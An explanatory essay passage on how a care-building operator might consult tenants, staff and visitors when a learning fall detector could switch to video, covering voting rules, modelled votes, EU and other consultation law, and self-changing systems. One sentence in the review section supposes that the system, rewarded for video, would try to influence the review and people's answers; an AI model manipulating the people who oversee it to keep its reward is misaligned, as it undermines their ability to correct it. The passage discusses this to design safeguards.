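Permanent video is much harder to judge because serious injuries are rare. Suppose injuries happen at random, at an average of 2.0 a year with motion sensors and 1.5 with video. The chance of seeing at most one injury in a year is 56% with video, but 41% even if video makes no difference. The tenants would therefore learn almost nothing from a good first year. Even if they knew the old rate exactly, it would take about 32 years for the expected difference in total injuries to reach twice the normal random variation.

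A six-month review therefore has to use more frequent events. The operator could measure how long fallen tenants wait for help, how many falls the cameras miss and whether visitors come less often. It could also combine its injury figures with those of similar buildings. It should choose these measures before the cameras go in, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the ones with good results.

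The operator also needs to prepare for reversal. If it removes the motion sensors when it installs the cameras, people at the review will have to choose between video and no fall detection at all. Keeping the old sensors in place for the first year costs money but leaves them a real choice. The default matters here as much as it did in the original question. If the cameras stay on unless somebody objects, the change may become permanent because nobody is paying attention. Having them switch off unless people renew their permission requires the operator to make its case again with actual results.

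The review should be able to end the change early, for instance after a leak, and it should include people who have joined since the first decision. Somebody other than the system should count the falls and the visits. The system would lose the reward it earns from video if the change were reversed, so it has as much reason to influence the review as it had to influence the first answer.

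## What to do when the people consulted disagree

A clear question and a generous deadline can still produce a divided answer. Suppose all 152 people reply to the notice about permanent video:

| Group | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 30 | 10 |
| Staff | 3 | 9 |
| Visitors | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 93 | 59 |

A simple majority accepts video by 93 to 59. A rule that nobody may overrule any group's majority rejects it, because the staff oppose it by 9 to 3. Adding up gains and losses also rejects it if each supporter gains 1 point, each opposing member of staff loses 10 and every other opponent loses 1:

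$$93 \times 1 - 9 \times 10 - 50 \times 1 = -47$$

The rules disagree because they weigh people's losses differently. A majority vote counts everyone equally, however much each person stands to gain or lose. The group rule does not compare gains and losses between groups, so the staff could block video over a trivial loss. It is a milder form of unanimity, which gives each person a veto, and its result depends on how the groups are drawn. If the operator counted tenants and staff as one group, the people in the building most days, that group would favour video by 33 to 19 and no group would object.

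The sum requires a common scale for everyone's gains and losses, and the result here depends on counting each opposing staff member's loss as 10 points. If each loses k points instead, the total is 43 − 9k, so video passes when k is below about 4.8. Staff who report their own losses therefore have a reason to say 10 even if the true figure is 4, and supporters have a similar reason to exaggerate their gains.

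An operator that sees the replies before choosing a rule can pick the rule that gives the answer it wants, so it should settle the rule with the people affected before anyone votes. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a budget among projects, citizens help set the numbers in the allocation rule before it runs, and each later gets a "voting receipt" that shows how the method spent their share.

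### Voting on several configurations

The notice also offered cameras that send only the outline of a fallen person. Suppose people rank three of the options like this:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Motion sensors | Outline cameras | Video |
| 48 | Video | Motion sensors | Outline cameras |
| 45 | Outline cameras | Video | Motion sensors |

As before, 93 people prefer video to the motion sensors. But 107 prefer the motion sensors to the outline cameras, and 104 prefer the outline cameras to video. Whichever option the operator picks, a majority would rather have one of the others, a situation known as Condorcet's paradox.

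Voting on two options at a time gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If people first choose between outline cameras and video cameras, the outline cameras win and then lose to motion sensors. If people first choose between outline cameras and motion sensors, the sensors win and then lose to video cameras.

The Borda rule avoids the cycle by giving each option points for its position in each person's ranking. With three options, a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. The motion sensors get 166 points, the outline cameras 149 and video 141, so the motion sensors win. If the notice had left out the outline cameras, video would have beaten the motion sensors by 93 to 59. Adding the outline cameras reverses that result even though nobody has changed their mind about the other two options. An operator that controls the list of options can therefore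 influence a Borda vote too.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings can remove every such fault. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, he set out conditions that a rule should meet:

- It can handle any coherent set of individual rankings.
- It always produces an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
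- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least two people and three options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings, its group ranking is never circular, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, it doesn't always follow the same person's preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Pairwise majority voting can produce a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The Borda count, which scores options by their position in each person's ranking, can reverse the order of two options when people change only where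 they rank a third.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. A majority vote between two options meets all the conditions, apart from the need to handle ties. Majority voting also works with more options if everyone's ranking is "single-peaked" along the same line, which means that each person has one favourite on the line and likes the options less the further they are from it. In the building, the line runs from the least to the most intrusive option: motion sensors, outline cameras, video. The economist Duncan Black showed that pairwise majorities don't form a cycle when rankings are single-peaked in this way. The rankings in Condorcet's paradox therefore can't all be single-peaked along any one line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

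In the building, the exceptions are the 48 people who want video but rank the outline cameras last, perhaps because they expect those cameras to miss falls. If a trial showed that the outline cameras worked well, and these people moved them up to second place, the outline cameras would beat the motion sensors by 93 to 59 and video by 104 to 48.

A rule can also use more information than rankings. Arrow thought that comparing different people's utility "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a planner may be justified in using welfare measures that are comparable between people. The sum of −47 uses such a measure, so it escapes Arrow's result, but only if someone can defend the claim that a nurse loses ten times as much as a visitor.

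### Averaging people's weights

Instead of holding a vote, the operator could ask each person how bad a year on camera would be for her, as a fraction of a serious injury. Suppose 140 people say 1/500 and the 12 staff say 1/50. The average is about 1/292, just above the break-even weight of 1/304, so the system keeps the motion sensors. This is equivalent to comparing the total loss people report, 0.52 of an injury, with the 0.5 that video avoids.

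The median answer is 1/500, which would lead the system to choose video. The median is harder to manipulate than the average. If all 152 people really thought a year on camera was as bad as 1/500 of an injury, one person who claimed it was as bad as a fifth of an injury could push the average past break-even, but she couldn't move the median. But the median would not reflect the staff's losses, however large, because the staff are a small minority.

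### Protecting the worst-off

Another rule is to choose the option under which the worst-off group does best. In the first example, switching to video gains the average tenant 0.5 points and the average visitor 0.2, while the average staff member loses 7.25. If the worst-off group is the one that loses most from the change, following this rule means keeping the motion sensors.

But "worst-off" can also mean those whose lives are going worst overall. Suppose frail tenants have a wellbeing of 30 points without video and 31 with it, while the nine staff who oppose it have 70 without it and 60 with it. The frail tenants are worst off either way, so an operator following the rule would choose video to raise their wellbeing by one point, even though each of the nine staff would lose ten. To apply this version, the operator needs to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

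Both versions can require giving up a great deal for a small benefit to a few people. The rule seems most useful for setting a minimum. The operator could rule out any option that leaves someone below an agreed level, then let people vote on the rest.

### Deliberation

Discussion can change people's views, which the rules so far treat as fixed. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about which of two patients should get a kidney. Some changed their minds about what mattered as they explained their answers. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reversed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count.

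In the building, the nine staff might explain that they would be on camera for whole shifts and that a manager could use the footage to discipline them. A visitor who had thought only of her own hour on Sundays might then vote differently. The discussion could also produce a better option, such as video that managers can't watch. If that cut each opposing staff member's loss from 10 points to 4, the sum would rise from −47 to +7, though the staff might still vote against it.

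Deliberation has its own drawbacks. A care assistant may say less with her employer in the room, and confident speakers may persuade others without having better reasons. A secret vote after the discussion would help with the first problem. Discussion also may not end in agreement, so the group still needs a rule for deciding. Deliberation also takes weeks, whereas a learning system may need to change its configuration several times a day.

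### Models that vote for people

A system can get an answer in seconds if it has already learned how each person tends to choose. It asks her to compare pairs of options and looks for the weights that best explain her choices. With β for her weights and x for the features of an option, her model scores the option as

$$\mu(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each person's model ranks the options by score, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

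Suppose a day nurse's choices suggest that she gives an option 10 points for each serious injury it avoids in a year and subtracts 0.2 for each hour a week it records her. Permanent video would avoid 0.5 injuries and record her for 36 hours a week, so it scores 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. Motion sensors score 0, and outline cameras, which avoid 0.4 injuries and record nobody, score 4. If the system later discovers that video only at night, when she isn't working, would avoid 0.3 injuries, its model of her preferences gives that option 3 points and ranks it second, although nobody has asked her about it. But if she actually objects to her manager watching the footage, the model can't represent her view, because it has no feature for who watches.

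*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) presented an early version of this idea, using people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. It acknowledged that people who were poorly informed or in a hurry might give inconsistent answers that lead to poor models.

### WeBuildAI

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried the method with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. The charity collects food that shops and canteens can't use, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers each had to place over 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places might mean longer drives, so the charity faced a trade-off between the interests of recipients and volunteers.

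The study lasted a year and had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: 3 staff, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. It went as follows:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of their last donation. A program learned a model from the answers.
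2. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and some then answered more comparisons to retrain the learned model.
3. Fifteen participants saw how both models behaved and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule.
4. For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.
5. The system showed the top twelve to a human dispatcher, with the reasons for each, and the dispatcher made the final choice.

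All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. That gave each staff member about eight times as many votes as each donor. Weights like these could decide the result in the fall-detector building. If tenants, staff and visitors each had a third of the votes, divided equally within the group, video would pass with 53%. If the staff had half the votes and the other two groups a quarter each, it would fail with 46%.

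Lee and colleagues then ran the models on records of 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the models' first choices scored 42 and the dispatchers' actual choices scored 68. The models' choices would also have sent more food to poorer areas and slightly reduced the median distance, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The system took about five seconds per donation.

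These results come from a replay of old records, so they don't show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have made the drives. The people who eat the food, who perhaps had the most at stake, had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people and that many didn't know where their food came from, which are understandable reasons for leaving them out.

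Taking part also affected how people saw each other. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the models showed that many didn't. Most participants said they trusted the charity more afterwards. One volunteer trusted it less, because its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she was glad that a person would make the final decision.

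### Heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asks people about the results of a whole policy instead of individual cases. Earlier studies often asked which of two patients should get an organ. In this study, each question compares two versions of the American heart transplant system on six measures: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. One version might save more people on the waiting list but give fewer transplants to patients from poor areas. Participants choose the version they prefer or answer "too close to call".

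The method assumes that each person has a fixed weight for each measure and narrows the weights down in two phases. The first phase asks at most 30 questions, and each answer rules out the weights that would have led to a different choice. With only one unknown weight, five well-chosen questions would cut the possible range to 1/32 of its original width, but six measures take more questions. In the second phase, the program asks the person to sort a sample of possible outcomes by comparing them, then discards every candidate that her answers show can't be the best.

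Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this gets within a chosen distance of her true weights if her answers contain no errors. They also show that if people could have any preferences in which more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome could grow exponentially with the number of measures. They therefore assume fixed weights, but a model with fixed weights can't represent a conditional preference, such as accepting a camera in the lounge only if there is none in the break room.

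The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. Each finisher then answered ten random test questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. Language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better. Among the 13 people who had written any, the best language model predicted 79.2% of the answers and the learned weights predicted 82.3%.

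Zilberstein and colleagues combined the participants' weights by scaling each person's to the same overall size and taking the average. This is equivalent to choosing the policy with the highest average score across participants. The scaling gives everyone the same influence, so a person who would be devastated by a bad policy counts no more than one who would barely notice it. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and no more than 0.12 for anything else. People disagreed considerably, and the standard deviation for survival on the waiting list was 0.20, more than two-thirds of the average.

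The researchers then trained a policy to maximise this combined score and tested it in a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American rules. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on people's exact weights. The weights made more difference to fairness. The transplant rate for patients from poor areas was 66.2% under the trained policy and 60.8% under the simpler one.

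The 95% also measures how well the policy fits the average weights of 26 people recruited through academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. Zilberstein and colleagues don't claim that patients have accepted the policy, and they note that averaging is only one way to combine people's weights.

### Prediction and agreement

A modelled vote is a prediction of what someone would say. It can give the operator information, but however accurate it is, it can't give the operator that person's permission.

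Errors also affect small groups more than large ones. Suppose each person in the building has a model that predicts their vote correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The models would still show an overall majority for video about 97% of the time, but about one time in six they would fail to show that most of the staff oppose it. On average, they would also record 12 of the 59 opponents as supporters. Errors in the other direction would partly offset those mistakes in a simple majority count, but the 12 people would still be recorded as agreeing when they had not.

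People's views also change after the program has learned them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, and people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, models also tended to become less accurate as people answered more questions after training.

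It isn't obvious which answer a model should follow. Many participants came to rely on fewer features over time. This may be because they worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or because they were tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The study covered only days and concerned strangers' kidneys. A tenant who has had a fall, or a nurse who has worked under cameras for six months, has much stronger reasons to change her mind than the participants did.

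### Authorising, renewing and overriding a model

A defender of modelled votes can reply that people may authorise a method without approving each result, as they do when they elect a representative. This is a good reply if people know what they are authorising. In *WeBuildAI*, participants inspected their models and chose between them. One man chose his own rule, which had predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that had predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles. A system that inferred people's weights from their behaviour and never showed them those weights would not have their authorisation.

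The authority also needs limits and an expiry date, like any other standing permission. A tenant might let her model vote on which outline cameras to use, but not on whether to record video. *WeBuildAI* left updating the models to later work, so it doesn't show how often people should renew their models.

The operator could check each person's model with ten new questions every four months and rebuild it after four or more errors. If a model's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60%, this test would catch the decline only 62% of the time, and it would wrongly fail 12% of the models that were still 80% accurate. More questions would make the test more reliable but would also tire people. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may lose interest if repeated consultations have no visible effect. A receipt showing how a person's model voted and what happened as a result might help keep her involved.

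A system that uses models to predict people's votes could send each person a receipt showing her predicted vote, then wait a week before acting so that she can correct it. Suppose the predicted vote is 93 to 59 in favour of video. If 18 of the 93 supporters said their predicted votes were wrong, video would lose its majority. But most people may never open the receipt, so whenever the operator needs permission, it should count only the votes that people have confirmed.

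Overriding also takes time, so it can't protect anyone from a decision the system carries out within seconds. It suits frequent, reversible choices within limits people have already accepted, where a correction can still change what happens next. The switch to permanent video allows weeks for a reply, which is enough time for the 152 people to vote on it themselves.

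## When the law requires consultation

Several laws may require the operator to consult some of the 152 people, however little it expects to learn from them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data must first assess how the processing could affect people, and Article 35(9) deals with asking for their views. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Other laws protect only people at work. They include the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, and Britain's Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives rights to works councils, which employees elect to represent them.

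| Duty | Whom to consult | About what | How early | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose data are involved, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | The planned processing | Before it starts | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Nobody, but employers must inform affected workers and their representatives | Use of a high-risk system at work | Before use | No |
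| AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody, but organisations may involve affected groups | Risks to fundamental rights | Before first use | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives | Introducing automated monitoring or decision-making, or substantially changing its use | Before the decision | No |
| 1996 Regulations | Employees, or representatives they elect | Their own health and safety | "In good time" | No |
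| Works Constitution Act, section 87 | The works council | Introducing and using technology that can monitor staff | Before use | Yes, but a conciliation board can settle a dispute |

### The people on camera

Only the GDPR's duty to consult extends to the visitors. The cameras would almost certainly need an impact assessment, because they would continuously record older people and employees. The operator would have to seek the views of the people recorded, or their representatives, "where appropriate", as long as this did not compromise commercial interests, public interests or security. After leaving the EU, Britain kept this wording in the section of its own GDPR headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*.

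"Where appropriate" gives the operator a lot of discretion. Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that an organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to ask, or if it goes against the views it receives. Difficulty reaching 100 visitors would be a poor reason not to ask them in a building where they all walk past the front desk, because the operator could ask them there.

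If the assessment finds a high risk that the operator can't reduce, the operator must consult the data protection regulator, which can forbid the cameras. But the operator doesn't have to follow the visitors' answers, though the GDPR does require each person's agreement if the operator chooses consent as its legal ground for filming. The operator can often rely on another ground instead, such as its legitimate interest in preventing injuries. A visitor may then object, and the operator may continue only if it can show compelling reasons.

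### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but the article doesn't require it to ask what they think. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 92* confirms that older duties to consult workers remain in force, including those in a 2002 EU directive. That directive covers businesses with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on which threshold a country has chosen, so it may not cover a building with 12 staff. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows countries to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better.

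The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how complaints will work, but they don't have to speak to anyone affected. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* suggests only that they "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties.

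The fall detector may not count as high-risk. Article 27 covers systems whose uses are listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes monitoring workers' performance but not detecting falls. A detector that was legally a medical device needing outside certification would be high-risk by a different route, to which Article 27 doesn't apply. If the operator set the system up to judge how staff behave, that use would be on the list, and the operator would have to inform the staff. An operator that provided a public service such as social housing would also have to assess the effect on people's rights.

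Neither duty applied in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification. The Omnibus also lets an organisation include relevant parts of its GDPR assessment in its rights assessment, so an operator that had asked the visitors for their views could use the answers in both.

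### Staff and their representatives

The British regulations of 1996 apply to employees who have no union safety representatives, while an older set from 1977 covers those who do. Employers must consult "in good time" about any measure that may substantially affect employees' health and safety, and about the health and safety consequences of new technology, including while planning it. The regulations don't specify a number of days. For the building, the sensible reading is that the operator should talk to the 12 staff before it orders the cameras, while their answers could still change the order.

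This consultation covers only the employees' own health and safety. A care assistant could raise the stress of working whole shifts on camera. Her fear that a manager will use the footage to discipline her is harder to include, except as a cause of stress. The regulations do not cover the visitors' privacy at all. The law on reasonable practicability also leaves out privacy.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to automated monitoring or decision-making, or to substantial changes in its use. The representatives may call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. A platform must also seek workers' views when it carries out its GDPR assessment, whereas other organisations must do so only "where appropriate". The directive gave EU countries until 2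 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive wouldn't cover the building's staff unless they got their shifts through such a platform.

Under all these laws, an employer that has listened properly may still go ahead, but a German employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so cameras bought only to detect falls would need agreement too. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the agreement, so the works council alone can't block the cameras forever.

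In a workplace with 12 employees, the works council is one person, and it exists only if the employees elect her. She could agree to the cameras on condition that managers never see the footage, which would protect the staff from the use they fear most and still give the tenants fall detection. But she represents the staff, and might reasonably accept cameras that are on only when staff are out of the room, which would be very bad for the visitors.

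The strongest legal right therefore belongs to 12 of the 152 people, and only in some countries. Elected bodies that an employer can consult have developed over a long time under employment law. The visitors have no such body, and neither do the tenants unless they form an association.

### Emergency research without consent

The duties so far depend on having time to ask. But doctors who want to test a treatment for cardiac arrest or severe bleeding can't get consent from an unconscious patient, and her family may arrive too late. Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some of these trials to enrol patients without consent.

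An ethics board must approve the trial, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in it. The main conditions are these:

- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients can't consent, the treatment can't wait for somebody to consent on their behalf, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand.
- The research could directly benefit the patients who take part.
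- The researchers couldn't practicably carry out the trial without the exception.

Before the trial starts, the researchers or the board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and where the patients will come from. The researchers must also publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits. During the trial, an independent committee monitors the results. If there is time, the researchers must try to reach a relative of the patient and give the relative a chance to object. They must tell the patient or her family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may leave it at any time. Afterwards, they must publish the results.

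The board has to consider the communities' answer and may demand changes or reject the trial because of it, but the answer isn't binding. A community also can't consent on behalf of a patient who later arrives by ambulance.

The record of these trials is mixed. One of the first tested a blood substitute made by Baxter on patients in shock from severe bleeding. It stopped early, after 24 of the 52 patients who received the substitute had died, compared with 8 of the 46 who received saline. People consulted beforehand couldn't have known that more patients would die with the substitute, since the purpose of the trial was to find out, so it was monitoring during the trial that protected later patients.

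A later trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, enrolled 714 patients at 29 American trauma centres. Residents could refuse to take part by wearing a bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial and were willing to wear it every day in case of an accident. Patients received PolyHeme in the ambulance, where no blood was available, and could continue receiving it in hospital for up to 12 hours after the injury. Kipnis, King and Nelson (2006), in *An Open Letter to Institutional Review Boards Considering Northfield Laboratories' PolyHeme Trial*, argued that the hospital stage broke the rule because hospitals have blood, which is an effective treatment. After 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the other patients, a difference that could have been due to chance.

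Patients' own views were more favourable in a trial of two familiar drugs for prolonged seizures. *Enrollment in Research Under Exception from Informed Consent* (Dickert and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with patients and relatives after enrolment. Most were glad to have been included, but some objected to the lack of consent. Such interviews can't include patients who died or people who refused to talk to the researchers. It's also easier to be glad of a trial when both treatments are already in common use.

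The analogy partly holds for the fall detector's night camera. A tenant on the floor can't discuss the camera, so the discussion has to happen earlier, with the kind of people it may affect. As under the American rule, that discussion should come with independent approval, monitoring while the system runs, and an explanation to the person afterwards. The PolyHeme dispute concerned an exception that was justified by the lack of blood in ambulances but stayed in use where that reason no longer applied. An emergency camera might similarly stay on after a nurse has reached the lounge.

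But the building wouldn't meet the rule's conditions. The rule requires that nobody could reasonably identify the patients beforehand, and the operator knows the tenants, staff and regular visitors by name and can ask them in advance. The rule also requires a possible benefit to the person enrolled. A tenant who has fallen may benefit from the camera, but the visitor sitting next to her is filmed for somebody else's benefit. Finally, researchers must normally go back to the board before they change a trial's written plan, while a system that changes its own behaviour each week has no such step unless somebody adds one.

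The cyclist beside a self-driving car, whom nobody can identify in advance, is the closer match. But even if the operator consulted cyclists as a group, the benefit condition would rule out a move that protects only the passenger.

### When a system changes itself

Most of these duties start when someone introduces a system or changes it substantially. A learning system can change a great deal without anyone introducing anything, which raises the legal question of whether that change triggers a duty to consult.

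The AI Act has the most detailed test. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification." *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change counts as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

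The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change that the system learns is not substantial if the provider, usually the company that made the system, determined it in advance and had it assessed at the start. The same change can therefore be substantial in one building but not in another. Suppose two makers sell high-risk fall detectors that can learn to switch from motion sensors to video. The first maker described the switch in its original assessment, so it needs no new one, even though the switch puts 152 people on camera. The second maker assessed only the motion sensors, so its system would probably need a new assessment, since CERRE lists new types of data among the changes that can affect compliance.

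CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition takes more work at the start but can spare the provider from repeating the assessment later. The exception is reasonable for engineering, because nobody could run a learning system that needed a new certificate after every update. It works badly as a trigger for consultation, because it measures how far a change departs from the provider's plan, and people who never saw the plan may find even a planned change enormous.

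Even a new assessment wouldn't give the affected groups a say, because the maker carries it out alone or with a certification body to show that the system complies with the Act. The operator's own rights assessment is more relevant, but Article 27 requires an update only when the operator "considers" that something has changed, and involving the affected groups is still optional.

CERRE's examples show how hard it is to decide what counts as a substantial modification. In one, a company uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. Its staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the maker provided. No code or training data has changed, but different people may now get interviews. In another, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and a second to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse on the ward. The second system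 sets its alarm threshold partly from the first one's estimate. A planned update improves the first system's estimates for older patients, and the second may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, yet the patients face a different risk. The fall detector could cause the same problem if its alarms also determined how many staff worked at night.

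Official guidance was still incomplete in 2026. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* records, but in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The Commission had published other draft guidelines on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Those drafts help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. CERRE recommends that the missing guidelines include criteria, examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. Its report appeared in a series that members including Apple and Microsoft supported or advised, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

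The Omnibus adds another uncertainty. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can go on selling the same model without meeting them until there is a "significant change" to the design. The explanation in the Official Journal doesn't address whether a system can change its own design by learning. A maker could argue that the design is the learning method, which stays the same even if the system behaves very differently after a year.

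The GDPR has a better trigger for privacy. Under Article 35(11), an organisation must, where necessary, review its processing at least when the risk to people changes, whatever caused the change and whether or not the maker foresaw it. Both imagined fall detectors would need a review when they switched to video. But the operator has to notice the change, and still has to seek views only "where appropriate".

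Small steps are easy to miss. Suppose the night camera has no yearly limit, and its use starts at 10 hours a year and rises by 5% a week as the system counts more movements as possible falls. No single week looks important, but after n weeks the yearly rate is

$$10 \times 1.05^{\,n} \text{ hours}$$

The rate doubles in about 14 weeks and reaches about 126 hours by the end of the year. An operator that compares each week with the one before will never find a substantial change. It has to compare the present rate with the 10 hours it told people about when it consulted them.

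Several duties in employment law concern an employer's decisions or the measures it introduces, so an employer whose system learns to film more could say that it never decided this. But the Platform Work Directive covers decisions "likely to lead to" substantial changes, and turning on a system's ability to learn may be such a decision. If so, the platform must consult before it turns learning on, and the consultation should cover the limits on what the system may learn to do. This seems the best reading, because otherwise a platform could avoid consultation by letting software make changes that its managers would have to discuss. Courts may still read the phrase more narrowly.

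A French case points towards early consultation. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council about them. The consultation had begun, but employees were already using the tools in a pilot, which the court held was a first stage of putting them into use. The case concerned tools that managers had chosen, not changes that a system had learned. But the same reasoning would make it difficult for an employer to justify letting a system try out cameras on its staff for a month without consultation, even if the employer called the trial an experiment.

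The German rule leaves a smaller gap, because the works council's right covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction. The council and the employer can therefore settle in advance which learned changes need a new agreement. For the fall detector, these might be a new kind of recording, a new room, a new use of the footage, or more than 20 hours of filming a year. If the system's learning called for one of these changes, it would have to keep its earlier configuration until the council agreed. The operator could promise tenants and visitors the same limits, but none of these laws would require it to ask for their agreement before relaxing them.
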